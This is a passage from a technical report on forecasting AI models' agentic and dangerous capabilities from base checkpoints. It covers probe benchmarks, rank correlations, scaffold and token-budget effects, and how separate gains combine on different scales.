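These records might help correct base-model scores. MiMo's base model left no change to grade in more than a third of its sessions. If post-training eliminated these empty results, and each model succeeded in those sessions as often as in its others, MiMo would rise from 37.7% to 57.7% and Qwen from 34.2% to 44.2%. This correctly predicts that MiMo would gain more, but the predicted gains are 20 and 10 points, while the actual gains were 36 and 15. The assumption of equal success is also doubtful, since a model is more likely to give up on hard tasks. With data from only two models, this is a hypothesis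 that needs testing on others before it can be used to correct scores.

Qin, Huang and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by fine-tuning four base models on the same 70,000 examples and testing them in SWE-agent. The two Qwen3.5 models gained only about 3 points over their ASAP scores, while Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma gained about 12 points each, ending at 19.6% and 18.7%. ASAP had apparently recovered nearly all the performance that this short SFT run could add for the stronger models, but much less for the weaker ones. The four models ranked in the same order under ASAP and after fine-tuning.

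Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reached 61.2% with Yu and colleagues' longer SFT, compared with 37.5% here, so the small gains for the Qwen3.5 models don't mean that they were near their limits.

### What a zero can show

Suppose a model fails all 500 tasks, with one attempt at each. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%, so 0.6% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate. If the model instead fails all 50 tasks on a smaller test, the bound is 5.8%.

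The calculation also bounds the average success rate when the tasks differ in difficulty, but it requires the failures to be independent. If the scaffold can't read the model's commands, all 500 attempts fail for that one reason, and we learn almost nothing else from them.

Even a 0.6% success rate could matter for later training, because in RL with groups of 16 attempts, about 9% of groups would include at least one success to learn from.

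The bound applies only to one set of weights in one test set-up, so it can't limit the score after post-training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 0.0% to 80.6%, and the bound calculated for its base model would not have ruled that out.

Post-trained models can also score zero because of the scaffold. On the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 solved none of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks in SWE-agent, while DeepSeek's V3 model solved 24%. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026) lists R1 at 2.0% in SWE-agent but 42.2% in Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed series of steps instead of letting it choose them. R1 could evidently fix many bugs, but not in SWE-agent, where its sessions averaged fewer than five steps, compared with 39 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

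A score of zero can also come from an overloaded server. Yu and colleagues found that when they sent too many requests at once, some responses came back empty and the system recorded them as ordinary failed attempts. One model scored zero under these conditions and 0.347 when they reran the test properly. They now keep requests below the server's limit and delete any empty results from an overloaded period.

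A developer who gets a zero on a dangerous-capability test should therefore check how many turns contained a valid command before drawing any conclusion about the model. If only half did, the model would probably have failed a long task however much it knew. If nearly all did, and the server was working properly, the zero is reasonable evidence that the checkpoint can't yet do the tasks in that scaffold, but it doesn't predict how the finished model will perform. To forecast that, Yu and colleagues built three probes that test a base model partway through a successful session, so it doesn't have to get through all the earlier turns by itself.

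## Tests that detect agentic ability below the floor

A base model that can't complete an agent session may still be able to make one good decision in the middle of it. Test designers can measure this by cutting off another agent's successful session partway and asking the base model about the next step. The model only has to pick a multiple-choice answer or continue a text, so it can score well above zero even when it would fail the whole task.

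### Questions made from successful runs

Qin, Xi and colleagues built APTBench this way, with 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on web research. In the bug-fixing questions, the model reads the task and the session so far, which can take up to 128,000 tokens. It then picks the best plan for the next step or writes the next command. The wrong plans come from later steps of the same session, so the model has to keep track of what the agent has already done.

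For questions about installing a project's software, a language model extracts the correct steps from the project's instructions, then makes wrong options by reordering, deleting or adding steps. For web research questions, the wrong options include reports deliberately made worse by a language model. Most questions come with three solved examples.

The average scores on the software half ranged from 22.7% for Llama 3.2 3B to 52.6% for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. But some parts of the test still had a floor. When 14 base models had to choose a test that reproduces a bug, all scored between 21% and 30%, about what guessing among four options would give. GLM-4.5 scored zero at writing the next bug-fixing command, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. The grader accepted only an exact match, so GLM-4.5's zero may be due to formatting.

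### Faulty questions, useful averages

APTBench's developers had people check the questions, but Yu and colleagues later audited 1,682 of the multiple-choice items on software and classed 727 (43.2%) as invalid because the option marked correct was wrong or wasn't the only correct one. The invalid share was 27% for items on choosing a bug fix and 90.5% for items on handling installation errors. One question asked how a dataset had been processed, and the marked answer was to reinstall a software package. In another, two options had identical text but only one counted as correct.

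The exact share is uncertain because the audit was largely automated and Yu and colleagues were proposing a rival test. Still, errors like these should make it harder to rank models with the audited test.

Yet the averages ranked models well. Yu and colleagues ran APTBench on ten base models and compared the results with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the post-trained versions. The rank correlation was 0.88 for the software half and 0.90 for the web-research half. It was 0.77 even for the error-handling questions, nine in ten of which had failed the audit.

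This may be because an invalid question can still separate strong models from weak ones. If a language model makes a "wrong" option by deleting an unnecessary step, both options may work, but a stronger model may be better at recognising the more complete one. In Qin, Xi and colleagues' results, the best models chose the marked answer to more than 80% of the error-handling questions, while the weakest did so for 17%. The web-research half also ranked coding agents about as well as the software half did, which suggests that both partly measure a model's general quality.

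That may be enough to choose between base models from different companies. Using the scores to guide training is riskier, because a model could get better at spotting altered options without becoming a better agent.

### Finding the step that solves the task

Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the task's own tests decide which actions are correct. They start with successful sessions by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Let *C* be the steps of a session that changed the code, and let *P*_T be all the changes made up to and including step *T*. Write *V*(*P*_T) = 1 if the tests pass with those changes and 0 if they fail. The decisive step is then

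*T*\* = min { *T* ∈ *C* : *V*(*P*_T) = 1 }

To find the first step after which the tests pass, a program replays the agent's session and tests the code at the midpoint, then repeats this on the earlier or later half depending on the result. For 16 code-changing steps, this takes about five test runs instead of up to 16. The search is reliable only if the tests keep passing once they have passed. If an agent fixed a bug, broke the code and then repaired it, the search could find the repair instead of the original fix.

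The base model reads everything before the decisive step, and Yu and colleagues then test it in three ways.

Decisive-Action BPB, or bits per byte, measures how well the model predicts the successful action. If the action has tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, and takes up |*B*| bytes, then

BPB = −(1/|*B*|) · Σⱼ log₂ P(*t*ⱼ | everything before *t*ⱼ)

A lower score is better. Dividing by bytes makes the scores comparable between models that split text into different tokens. The calculation leaves out the fixed formatting around a command. On sessions from the SWE-Pro benchmark, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 0.092 and Nemotron Nano scored 0.149. For a 1,000-byte action, these scores mean probabilities of 2⁻⁹² and 2⁻¹⁴⁹. Both models would almost never write that exact action, but many other edits might fix the same bug.

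BPB can miss the difference between a working edit and one that fails because of a single character. Patch MCQ tests this directly by showing the model the successful action and three alternatives that failed the same tests from the same point. The model can reason for up to 1,000 tokens before the evaluator reads its probabilities for A, B, C and D. The evaluator repeats this with the options in four different orders, so that each option appears once under each letter. For option *o*, the final score is

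*p̄*(*o*) = ¼ · Σᵣ P(letter of *o* in order *r*)

The option with the highest average is the model's answer, and the rotation largely cancels any preference for a particular letter.

In prefix-conditioned pass@*K*, the base model takes over the session just before the decisive step and has up to three steps to finish the task. It makes *K* attempts, the evaluator runs the tests on each, and the score is the share of tasks with at least one success. Unlike BPB and Patch MCQ, this test gives credit for any working edit, including one that no other model has written.

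The table gives the results for ten base models as percentages, along with the SWE-bench Verified scores of their post-trained versions. The probe uses sessions from DeepSWE, a separate set of coding tasks, so that it isn't built from the benchmark it is meant to predict.

| Base model | Post-trained score | Patch MCQ, DeepSWE | pass@32, DeepSWE | pass@32, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
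| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.6 | 50.3 | 45.8 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.0 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 79.6 |
| Hy3-Preview | 78.0 | 50.8 | 26.7 | 76.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 71.3 | 40.5 | 21.7 | 68.4 |
| Nemotron Ultra | 70.7 | 46.1 | 26.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 69.2 | 38.8 | 25.0 | 63.3 |
| Nemotron Super | 60.5 | 41.2 | 14.2 | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 57.6 | 35.6 | 10.8 | 51.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 52.0 | 34.8 | 10.8 | 48.0 |
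| Nemotron Nano | 38.8 | 28.7 | 2.5 | 35.7 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved none of the DeepSWE tasks when it had to run whole sessions by itself, but it completed nearly half when started from the decisive step. This is strong evidence that it failed because it had trouble running a session, rather than because it couldn't write the fixes. It doesn't show that the model could have found the bugs, because a stronger model has usually explored the repository and worked out what is wrong by the decisive step.

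### How much ten models can show

Decisive-Action BPB, built from DeepSWE sessions, had a rank correlation of 0.964 with post-trained SWE-bench Verified scores, compared with −0.394 for HumanEval. Two other tests that used DeepSWE sessions, Patch MCQ and pass@32, had correlations of 0.867 and 0.951. RepoBench, in which a model completes code using other files in the same repository, had a correlation of 0.830.

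If there are no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. For ten models, 0.964 means that the squared differences add up to 6, the same as three swaps between neighbours. When Yu and colleagues averaged BPB over every step of the session instead of using only the decisive one, the sum was 14 and the correlation was 0.915. Most of that improvement came from putting two pairs of models in the right order.

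Yu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and treat the correlations as indicative. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.84 to 0.99 for BPB, 0.5 to 0.97 for Patch MCQ, 0.4 to 0.96 for RepoBench and −0.83 to 0.33 for HumanEval. There is therefore good evidence that BPB ranks these models better than HumanEval does, but little evidence that Patch MCQ ranks them better than RepoBench, which doesn't need any agent sessions.

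Even these intervals are probably too narrow. They assume ten independent models, but three are Nemotrons and two are DeepSeek-V4 models. Yu and colleagues also tried several scoring methods, values of *K* and sources of sessions against the same ten post-trained scores. The correlation for pass@K on sessions from SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.988 with 16 attempts to 0.906 with 32. Choosing among these settings could make the best results look better than they would on new models.

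The kind of task in a test seems to matter more than the spread of its scores. Yu and colleagues suggest that the older coding tests may do badly because their scores are bunched together. On MBPP, another test of writing short functions, all ten models scored between 67.2% and 86.0%, and the rank correlation was only 0.091. But RepoBench ranked the models much better, even though its scores were closer together, between 73.2% and 82.8%.

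The post-trained models also come from different companies with different recipes. This could hide a good probe's accuracy, since a strong base model may get weak post-training. It could also make a poor probe look accurate if companies that are good at pre-training tend to be good at post-training too. Three of the base models kept the same order after identical SFT, which is reassuring, but three models would match by chance one time in six.

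The probes transferred fairly well to other agentic tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, the correlations ranged from 0.927 to 0.976. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they fell to 0.833 for BPB and 0.796 for Patch MCQ, although pass@32 reached 0.930. Kimi K2 ranks fourth of the ten on SWE-bench Verified but eighth on Terminal-Bench, so no single ranking of the base models could match both.

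### Why ranking well does not give the level

A safety decision depends on a model's score after post-training, which the probes don't measure directly. Hy3-Preview and Nemotron Ultra had the same pass@32 on DeepSWE, but their post-trained versions scored 78.0% and 70.7%. Gaps between models on the probe can also widen or shrink after post-training. GLM-4.5-Air led Nemotron Nano by 8 points on the probe and by 19 points after post-training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro led Hy3-Preview by 19 points on the probe but by less than 3 after post-training.

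In the last column of the table, nine of the ten pass@32 scores on SWE-bench Verified sessions are within 7 points of the post-trained scores. This agreement is probably a coincidence, because nothing in the method explains why 32 attempts should match one attempt by a finished model. With 8 attempts, every score is 12 to 23 points below the post-trained one, although the ranking is slightly better. The SWE-bench Verified part also uses only 98 selected tasks that a stronger model had already solved.

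A metric can rank models very well on two benchmarks without showing that a model scores much higher on one than on the other. Decisive-Action BPB gave Gemma's base model the same score in both comparisons, but the post-trained version scored 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The metric's rank correlation was slightly higher on the multilingual benchmark.

A developer could forecast a model's finished score from its probe score by fitting a line to past models. The Pearson correlation between Decisive-Action BPB and SWE-bench Verified, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.965. A line fitted to the ten models would typically miss their finished scores by about 4 points. For an eleventh model from the same population, the 95% range would extend at least 9 points either side of the forecast, or nearly 14 if the forecast used pass@32.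 A newer post-training recipe could put the finished score outside either range.

### Other ways to predict without running an agent

Outside agentic tasks, how well a base model chooses between a good answer and a slightly flawed one can also predict its post-trained performance. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of this kind called RuDE. It has 28,683 pairs of responses covering medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. Gemini 3 Pro writes a response that meets every item on a checklist, then a version of similar length that fails a chosen number of items. GPT-4.1 checks both. People who reviewed 100 examples agreed with the automatic labels 92% of the time.

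For a prompt *x*, a good response *y*⁺ and a flawed one *y*⁻, Li and colleagues define a model's score as

*S* = share of pairs where log P(*y*⁺ | *x*) > log P(*y*⁻ | *x*)

The model sees both responses, labelled A and B, after two solved examples. Across 16 base models, RuDE scores had Pearson correlations above 0.90 with the post-trained versions' performance on the same kinds of work. Li and colleagues also trained three base models with RL on medical questions, and the models' final ranking matched their ranking by RuDE score. Qwen3-4B, which had the higher RuDE score, beat the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

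Part of RuDE's score may come from following the answer format. Guessing between two options would give 50%, yet Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% on the easiest pairs. A model is unlikely to prefer the worse response that often, so the grader presumably counted some unreadable answers as wrong. Scores also depend heavily on the difficulty of the pairs. On complex instructions, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 93.1% when the flawed response broke five requirements and 70.1% when it broke one. RuDE doesn't test whether a model can act over many steps.

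In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) predicted both the level and the ranking of models' agentic scores. They took 14 models and 19 ordinary benchmarks, on subjects such as planning and reading web pages, and selected the 100 questions that best predicted a given agentic score. They used a linear formula to weight a model's results on those questions. To test the method, they left out each model in turn, selected the questions and fitted the formula using the other 13, and predicted the omitted model's score.

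On SWE-bench Verified, the average error was only 2.09 points, but the rank correlation was 0.67. NVIDIA's probes had the opposite problem. Strong models have similar scores, so a forecast can have a small error even if it is poor at telling them apart. The Pearson correlation was 0.61. With that correlation, even a perfectly calibrated forecast would have a typical error only about a fifth smaller than predicting the average every time. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the error was 5.77 points and the rank correlation was 0.79.

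Song and colleagues suggest using PACE to monitor training checkpoints, but the 14 models used to fit its formula had all been post-trained. They warn that errors may grow for models unlike those 14, and a base checkpoint is very different from a finished assistant. The questions selected for SWE-bench Verified also included many visual puzzles because those separated the 14 models well, though such puzzles may have little to do with fixing bugs.

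Researchers can also examine a checkpoint's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a question, instead of its answers. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict from these hidden states how likely the model is to answer the question correctly. To train the network, they had a checkpoint answer each question several times and recorded its success rate.

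AUROC measures accuracy here as the chance that the network gives a higher score to a question the model usually gets right than to one it usually gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. On an Olmo 3 7B checkpoint, AUROC averaged 0.79 across six knowledge, reasoning and coding tests, compared with 0.58 for a prediction from the model's loss on the question. A network trained on an early Olmo checkpoint still scored 0.75 on the last pre-training checkpoint, and one trained on Apertus 8B transferred almost as well. Evaluating a checkpoint took about 3 minutes instead of 47, not counting the time to train the network.

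These networks predict a checkpoint's current performance, not its performance after post-training. Liu and colleagues trained separate networks for the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Olmo, and they didn't include any agentic tasks. If a base model failed every such task, every training label would be zero, and the network would have no successes to distinguish from failures. Labels from the post-trained versions of earlier models might avoid this problem, but using them would be a different experiment.

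The network could also discriminate well between questions and still mispredict the average score. When Liu and colleagues damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, its real score fell from 49.8% to 29.2%. The network predicted a fall from 51.6% to only 45.6%, though its AUROC was still 0.76.

### Applying the method to dangerous abilities

None of these five projects tests a dangerous ability, but some of their methods could be used to test one. NVIDIA's method requires successful sessions and an automatic check. Many hacking exercises have both, because an agent wins by recovering a secret string from a computer it has broken into. An evaluator could let a base checkpoint take over a successful session shortly before the break-in and count how often it succeeds.

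The decisive step would need a different definition outside coding. In a coding task, the tests pass as soon as the agent makes the right edit, but in a hacking exercise the check may pass only when the agent copies out the secret, which can be trivial once the difficult part is over. The evaluator would need intermediate checks, such as whether the agent has gained access to a protected account. Biological work may have no quick and safe automatic check.

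A frontier developer may also have no successful session to replay. If the developer is worried that a new model will be the first to complete some attack, no older model can supply the opening steps, so a human expert would have to write them.

Ranking models without forecasting their exact scores would still be useful if the developer knew how earlier models turned out. If a new checkpoint outranked the base version of a model that crossed a danger threshold after post-training, the developer would have good reason to expect the new model to cross it too. A lower rank would be much weaker evidence that the new model will stay below the threshold, because it may get a better post-training recipe than the old one did.

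## Scaffolds and inference-time compute

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in one scaffold and 99.9% in another, with the same weights. A forecast of a finished system's score therefore has to account for the scaffold and inference-time compute as well as the later training. Measuring the gain from each separately and adding them up is unreliable, because a scaffold that greatly helps a tuned model may do nothing for a base checkpoint.

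### How a score rises with the weights fixed

Tools let a model offload work it does badly, such as long arithmetic. A better loop shows the model its error messages and keeps a summary of earlier steps when the session gets too long to reread. A larger token budget allows longer reasoning and more steps. A model that runs out of tokens before finishing a task fails it, even if it was doing well.

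More attempts also help, but only if the system has a way to choose between them. With an automatic checker, such as a test suite, it can keep whichever attempt passes, so its score rises towards pass@k. Without one, it must take a majority vote or rely on another model's ratings. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) quotes a finding by Brown and colleagues that voting and ratings stop improving results after several hundred samples, while the share of problems solved at least once kept rising as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude.

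To measure how much a checker helps, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let models submit answers repeatedly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They told the models either whether each answer was correct or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with correctness feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without.

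Even the smaller gains relied on a checker, because the grader gave credit if any submission was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. The biggest drop was on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Some ways of using extra computation help even without a checker. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, drew answers from a base model in proportion to *p*^α, where *p* is the probability of the whole answer and α is greater than 1. This sharpens the distribution, favouring answers that were already likely under the model. Sharpening each token separately can give a different result. Suppose a model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and then has ten equally likely ways to continue, while B, at 40%, has only one. With α = 2, sharpening the first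 token alone raises A to 69%. Sharpening whole answers raises B to 82%, because the single answer that starts with B has a probability of 40%, while each of the ten that start with A has only 6%.

Karan and Du report that their method nearly matched RL on MATH-500, HumanEval and GPQA, and sometimes beat it. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) report that the method needed about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on MATH-500. They found an approximation that runs over ten times faster.

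Gains that depend on a checker matter more for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, than for biological work.

### METR's study of 2024

In March 2024, METR published an early attempt to compare a developer's post-training with an outside evaluator's improvements to the scaffold. METR tested agents on 195 tasks from 12 families, including solving programming puzzles, repairing broken servers, building small web services, and answering science questions with web access. It ran the tasks in small families three times each, which gave those families more weight. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the total weight, and cybersecurity made up 2%.

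METR built four scaffolds. The basic one had a short prompt and could run Bash and Python commands. The second used OpenAI's chat format and function calls. The third added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. The fourth generated eight possible actions at each step and took the one rated highest by a reward model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings.

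METR tested three versions of GPT-4 in the basic scaffold: the base model, the first release and an update from June 2023. It added a worked demonstration for the base model. It then tested the June version in the other scaffolds, and GPT-3.5 Turbo in all four. The study left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task.

The GPT-4 base model solved 5% of the tasks and the June version solved 30%. METR reports the gain as 26 points, calculated before rounding. This was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. The comparison is roughly similar to a compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement as extra training compute. METR's changes to prompts, tools and action selection raised the June version's score from 30% to 38%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

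METR tentatively concluded that a model competently tuned to act as an agent is hard to make much more capable through scaffolding. This is plausible because a tuned model makes few of the formatting errors that ruin a base model's sessions, so a better prompt has less to fix.

The 8-point gain is a weak estimate. Each score had a 95% interval of about ±6 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 16 points, though using the same tasks for both probably narrows this range. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public interface and left some obvious techniques untried, so a better-equipped team might have gained more. The 26-point figure may be too high, because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model. METR had also dropped some task families that a GPT-4 Turbo agent couldn't solve at all, which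 may have exaggerated the differences between agents.

The study also didn't report how the base model performed in the more elaborate scaffolds. It measured the gain from post-training in a simple scaffold and the gain from scaffolding on a tuned model, so it can't show whether a base model would have gained the same 8 points.

### Large and small scaffold gains in 2026

METR (2026) returned to the question in February with much stronger models. It compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes in half of its attempts. When METR resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 tied, doing better with Claude Code than with a simple loop in 50.7% of samples. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's scaffold in only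 14.5% of samples.

Other tests of the same model found a difference between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

The gain was far larger on ARC-AGI-3. An agent must work out the rules of each game by playing, and it scores higher when it needs fewer actions relative to people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds. In the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long session with a summary.

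| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

Astra didn't do better by spending more. At maximum effort, the run cost $26,098 in the Standard scaffold and $17,332 in the Provider Adapter.

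OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism in July. The official scaffold deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the session passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the explanation.

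These results are compatible with METR's conclusion. METR's simple scaffolds let models work more or less as they had learned to, so a more elaborate scaffold improved performance little, whereas ARC Prize's Standard scaffold removed something Astra relied on. Scaffolding adds little to a well-tuned model only if the starting scaffold suits the way the model was trained.

OpenAI's explanation also shows why a base checkpoint might not gain from the same settings. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before acting and keeps that reasoning in the session. A base checkpoint that hasn't learned to reason before acting would have little useful reasoning to keep.

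### Score against token budget

McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. They used one simple scaffold with compaction and repeated submissions. The table shows the average gain over the score at the usual budget, or at the highest published budget where these vary.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
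|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. This agrees with METR's February tests, where raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. By contrast, HealthBench scores levelled off within a budget of only 16,000 tokens.

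Hacking tasks keep rewarding larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, so that

*S*(*t*) ≈ *a* + *b* · log₂ *t*

where *t* is the number of tokens and each doubling adds *b* points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings at about 5.4 points each. If the trend continued, 100 million tokens would give about 35%. About 8% of AISI's tasks yielded only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, yet a run at the higher limit cost around $10 on average. A developer can't dismiss these successes as too expensive for an attacker.

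The token budget has an even larger effect on estimated time horizons. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, and the trend across the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. A developer who uses last year's model to estimate the gain from a larger budget will probably underestimate the gain for this year's.

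### Why separate gains don't add up

Suppose a developer has a base model and a tuned model, and a plain and a full scaffold. The interaction between post-training and the scaffold is

*I* = [*S*(tuned, full) − *S*(tuned, plain)] − [*S*(base, full) − *S*(base, plain)]

If *I* is zero, the scaffold adds the same number of points to both models, and the developer can predict the finished score by taking the base model's score in the plain scaffold and adding the two gains measured from it. Otherwise, the prediction is off by exactly *I*. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses the same idea for any number of models and scaffolds. It gives each model and each scaffold an average effect, and calls the remainder for each pair the interaction.

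The Astra results show that gains from effort and scaffolding can't simply be added together, even when the weights stay the same. Starting from 17.5% at low effort in the Standard scaffold, maximum effort added 45.2 points and the Provider Adapter added 80.5. Adding both gains to the starting score predicts 143%. The actual score with both changes was 98.6%, only 0.6 points higher than with the Provider Adapter at low effort. The 100% ceiling explains part of the shortfall, but the effects of the two changes also overlap, since a model that keeps its earlier reasoning has less to work out again each turn.

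Public leaderboards show that a scaffold's benefit depends on the model, even when scores are well below the ceiling. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compared submissions to SWE-bench Verified that used the same models in different scaffolds. EPAM's scaffold beat SWE-agent by 19 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 10 with Claude Sonnet 4. EPAM's scaffold and Agentless ranked in opposite orders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Six of the nine interactions tested were statistically significant. Different teams made these submissions at different times, so some of the differences may come from how much work each team did.

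A simple sum of a model effect and a scaffold effect nevertheless explained 98.9% of the variation in part of this data. This is less impressive than it sounds because the fit used 16 parameters, covering 10 scaffolds and 7 models, to match only 20 average scores.

Model rankings may change less than scores do when the scaffold changes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that rankings stayed roughly the same even though scores changed, perhaps because no scaffold can easily lift a weak model past a much stronger one. But this depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistent the rankings of the same models were across scaffolds and got 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, with wide uncertainty around the lower figure.

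All these comparisons use post-trained models. The interaction is probably larger when one of the models is a base checkpoint, and could go in either direction.

The gains from post-training and from the scaffold can depend on each other. Five of the six base checkpoints that Yu and colleagues tested solved nothing in an ordinary scaffold, so more tools or a larger budget might well have added nothing either. Suppose a checkpoint scores zero in both the plain and the full scaffold, and its tuned version scores 30% in the plain one and 60% in the full one. Adding the 30-point gain from tuning to the zero gain from the scaffold predicts 30%, half the real score. Such an underestimate is dangerous because the developer will think the finished system is safer than it is.

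The gains from post-training and inference-time compute can also overlap. If RL mostly makes rare successes common, sampling many answers and keeping one that passes a check captures some of the same improvement. Suppose a checkpoint scores 20% on a mathematics test, 50% with many checked attempts and 55% after RL. Adding both gains to the original score predicts 85% for the RL model with many checked attempts, but it might reach only 65%. Power sampling should overlap with RL in the same way, since both concentrate a model's probability on answers that were already likely.

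McFadyen and colleagues' results fit this distinction, although they compared generations of finished models, which differ in more than post-training. Newer models reached higher scores in long sessions but gained less from splitting a fixed budget between ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one.

ASAP's adapted scaffold improves a base model's score mostly by making up for habits the model lacks, such as writing valid commands, which post-training also teaches. The gain therefore doesn't estimate what a product scaffold will add later, and adding the full gain from SFT to an ASAP score would count the improvement from those habits twice.

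The formula for the gap avoids these errors because it adds up gains that are each measured on the weights from the previous step. A developer with only a checkpoint can't measure the gains this way because the tuned weights don't exist yet. The best substitute is a single correction, fitted to past models, for the combined effect of training and the full scaffold. The checkpoint test can use a scaffold adapted to base models, as long as it is the same one every time. The finished models should all be scored with the token budget that the new system will have. Otherwise, the correction will count gains from a larger budget as gains from training.

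## Points, ratios, log-odds or compute: the scale of the gap

Adding two gains in percentage points gave GPT-6 Astra a predicted score of 143% on ARC-AGI-3. Adding them in log-odds, where a success rate *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), can never predict a score above 100%. This method predicts 99.7%, and Astra scored 98.6%, so it fell short of 100% by 1.4 points, about five times the predicted 0.3. Using log-odds prevents impossible scores but doesn't correct for the overlap between the two gains.

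A correction that applies the gap measured at one checkpoint to another has the same problem. Assuming a constant gap means something different on each scale, so the forecasts are very different when the checkpoints have different scores before post-training.

### Eight scales

Let *s* be the checkpoint's score and *S* the finished system's score, both as fractions between 0 and 1.

| Scale | Size of the gap | A constant gap is plausible if post-training... |
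|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 100(*S* − *s*) | adds a block of solved tasks of the same size to every checkpoint |
| Ratio | *S*/*s* | repairs a fault that costs every checkpoint the same share of its successes |
| Share of errors removed | (*S* − *s*)/(1 − *s*) | rescues the same share of every checkpoint's failures |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | (*S* − *s*)/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the chance score | adds the same share of answers that the model knows, leaving guesses aside |
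| Log-odds | ln[*S*/(1 − *S*)] − ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)] | multiplies the odds of success by the same factor |
| Compute-equivalent gain | *C*′/*C*, where *C*′ is the training compute that would give the same improvement | is worth the same multiple of compute at every model size |
| Time horizon | *H*/*h*, the finished horizon over the checkpoint's | multiplies the length of task the model can do by the same factor |
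| Latent ability | Θ − θ, the difference between two fitted ability scores | raises one underlying ability by the same amount |

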